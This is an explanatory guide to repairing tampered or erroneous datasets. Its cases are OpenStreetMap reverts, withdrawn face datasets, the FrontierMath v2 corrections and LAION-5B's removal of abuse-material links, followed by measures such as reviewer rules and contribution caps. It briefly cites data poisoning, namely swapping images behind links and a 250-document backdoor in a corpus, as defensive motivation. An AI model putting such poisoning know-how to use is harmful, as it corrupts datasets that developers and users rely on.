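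Rollback programs can only apply a fixed rule to conflicts. The tool described in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Osm revert* normally removes elements that conflict with a rollback, which can delete honest work. Users can make it skip those elements instead, on the assumption that someone has already fixed them, but this can leave damage in place.

Contributors may also have copied the bad material elsewhere. In *Post-License Change Cleanup Redaction*, a mapper called pnorman recorded a further manual removal after the licence change, mostly of content that people had copied and pasted back into the map. A dataset maintainer can search other items for a tampered sentence or figure before declaring the repair finished.

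Dirty reverts, where someone has edited the item since the tampering, become more likely with time. If an item receives one edit every ten days on average, at random times, the chance that nobody has edited it since the tampering is 90% after a day, 50% after a week and 5% after a month. The OpenStreetMap Wiki nevertheless warns against reverting early just to avoid conflicts. Locking the item while waiting for the contributor's reply prevents conflicting edits without prejudging the case.

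### Copies, derived datasets and trained models

Repairing a dataset at its source doesn't change the copies people already have. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, traced what happened to several image collections after their owners withdrew them. Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face images, from its website in 2019 but didn't say on the page that people should stop using it. Less than two months later, somebody uploaded it to a file-sharing site, and researchers later used the underlying data in hundreds of papers.

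Derived datasets are even harder to reach. The owners of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because of offensive content and asked people to delete their copies. But CIFAR-10 and other datasets derived from Tiny Images or the similar collection ImageNet stayed in use without a systematic check for the same problems.

A trained model keeps what it learned from the old version until its developer retrains it or takes it down. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required a photo app company, Ever, to delete the models it had developed from users' photos, as well as many of the photos. A dataset maintainer cannot require this and can only tell developers what was wrong with the data.

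### What a useful notice contains

Many retraction notices give too little information. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) examined 13 retracted research datasets, most of them linked to scientific papers. Some notices explained what was wrong with the data, while others said only that an article had been retracted. Only one of the repositories blocked new downloads. In the five cases with enough information, retraction came between 0 and 1,871 days after publication.

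Here is an invented notice for a benchmark:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 2.3 and 2.4 (use 2.5 instead) |
| Hashes | The root hash of each version |
| Items | Questions 88, 212 and 340, with the old and new answers |
| Reason | Wrong answers entered as corrections, with coordination suspected but not proven |
| Scores to recompute | Every score on 2.3 or 2.4, by regrading stored answers |
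| Derived datasets | The 100-question short edition, which includes question 212 |
| Contact | An address for questions and appeals, with a date for replies |

The root hash helps users who have lost track of which version they downloaded. For a training corpus, the notice should also give each bad item's hash, web address and snapshot date, because developers often merge several corpora and change the text. The notice shouldn't name suspected contributors, since users don't need their names to repair a copy.

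The notice has to be where users will see it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends keeping it on the page that the dataset's permanent identifier leads to, with the original description. The maintainer can also email known users and ask sites that host copies to post the notice. One record in Curty's study had "RETRACTED" added to every file name, so that anyone who shared a file would also share the warning.

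OpenStreetMap went further in 2012 and moved its regular update files to a new address. Users who wanted updates had to decide whether to accept the deletions immediately or wait until volunteers had filled the gaps.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

Two dataset re-releases show how repair works in practice, although neither followed proven tampering. One corrected errors in a benchmark, and the other removed links to unlawful content from a training dataset.

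FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but promised a full human review before it published corrected scores. It released version 2 on 12 June, 32 days later. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives these changes:

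| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 FrontierMath problems (42%). It kept version 1 available so researchers can still check old results. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI has recomputed scores for some notable models and plans to add more, but some older results may never have a version 2 equivalent.

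Comparing scores across the two versions would be misleading. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 40%. If it had failed all seven that Epoch AI removed, its score would rise to 47% (20 out of 43) without it solving anything new.

### LAION-5B's withdrawal and return

LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion links to images, with captions. On 19 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and asked everyone to delete their copies or remove the suspect links (LAION, 2024). It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

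LAION compared its own hashes with hashes of known illegal images and links, supplied by child protection organisations and the Stanford researcher, so it didn't have to open any of the pictures. The hashes that made this clean-up possible were computed in 2023 as a defence against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could swap the images behind a dataset's links. The comparison identified 2,236 links. The source with the most matches accounted for 1,714 of them, so relying on any one source would have missed at least 500.

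When Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, LAION found such information in only some of them but removed every match as a precaution. Losing a few hundred harmless pictures has little effect on a dataset of that size, but wrongly removing 399 questions could ruin a benchmark.

A public list of the 2,236 links would have helped people find illegal material, so LAION told owners of old copies to compare them with the new version and delete everything no longer there. Because LAION had also filtered out tens of millions of other links, the comparison doesn't reveal which links were suspect. Developers of derived datasets can use the same method. LAION no longer offers the old version, which makes earlier experiments harder to repeat exactly, but keeping it online, as Epoch AI did with the old version of FrontierMath, would have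 been unacceptable.

The new version didn't repair models already trained on the old one. Stanford's researchers had recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway had by then removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a well-known image generator, from Hugging Face, but that couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

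LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before Stanford published them. Someone who finds tampering should normally tell the maintainer first, unless the maintainer is a suspect.

### Making a repeat harder

After an incident, a maintainer could extend the requirement for two unrelated reviewers from answer keys to other sensitive items, such as a candidate's page. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of bad edits, together they catch 84%, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. The rule also doubles the reviewing work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of a newcomer's good edits, again independently, requiring both to approve raises the rejection rate to 19%. Asking reviewers to give a reason and allow a second attempt would reduce the number of good edits lost.

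A waiting period could keep edits from new accounts out of releases for, say, 30 days. This would stop someone who opens accounts the day before a snapshot, but not an operator who opened them months earlier. The delay would also affect people such as students on a short course, who may never see their work published, and readers, who would have to wait for a newcomer's correction of a real mistake. Established contributors could be allowed to check urgent corrections and release them early.

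A cap on one contributor's share limits the damage an account can do, but a percentage cap can be far too high. One per cent of a 10-million-document corpus is 100,000 documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for their backdoor. Three accounts could supply that many even under a cap of 100 documents each, so the cap should apply to groups of accounts that the maintainer has linked. A cap this low would also turn away a librarian whose first contribution is 5,000 texts in a language with few other sources, but the maintainer could accept such a collection after a separate review.

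OpenStreetMap's limit on how fast new accounts can edit misses some abusive users and can obstruct legitimate ones. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* found that the limit would not have affected hundreds of users whom moderators blocked, but explains that its purpose was to limit the damage from one kind of vandalism, not to catch everyone. It can also hinder newcomers at mapathons, where groups map many buildings in a few hours. In the GitHub discussion *Add the ability to rate limit edits (PR #4319)*, someone passed on a report from a mapper who had opened a new account and tried to upload about 1,100 objects. The limit apparently stopped the upload partway through and left the map scrambled. Rejecting the whole upload before saving any of it would have avoided that.

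Doing nothing can drive away experienced contributors instead. In the same discussion, zstadler (2023) reported spending more than three weeks reverting vandalism and would rather limit newcomers than lose veteran mappers. Harel M (2023) wrote in *Limit number of edits per user and day (#2342)* that vandalism in Israel and the time it took to undo had made some veterans question whether to continue. A maintainer can give each new limit an end date and count how many honest newcomers it stops before deciding whether to renew it.
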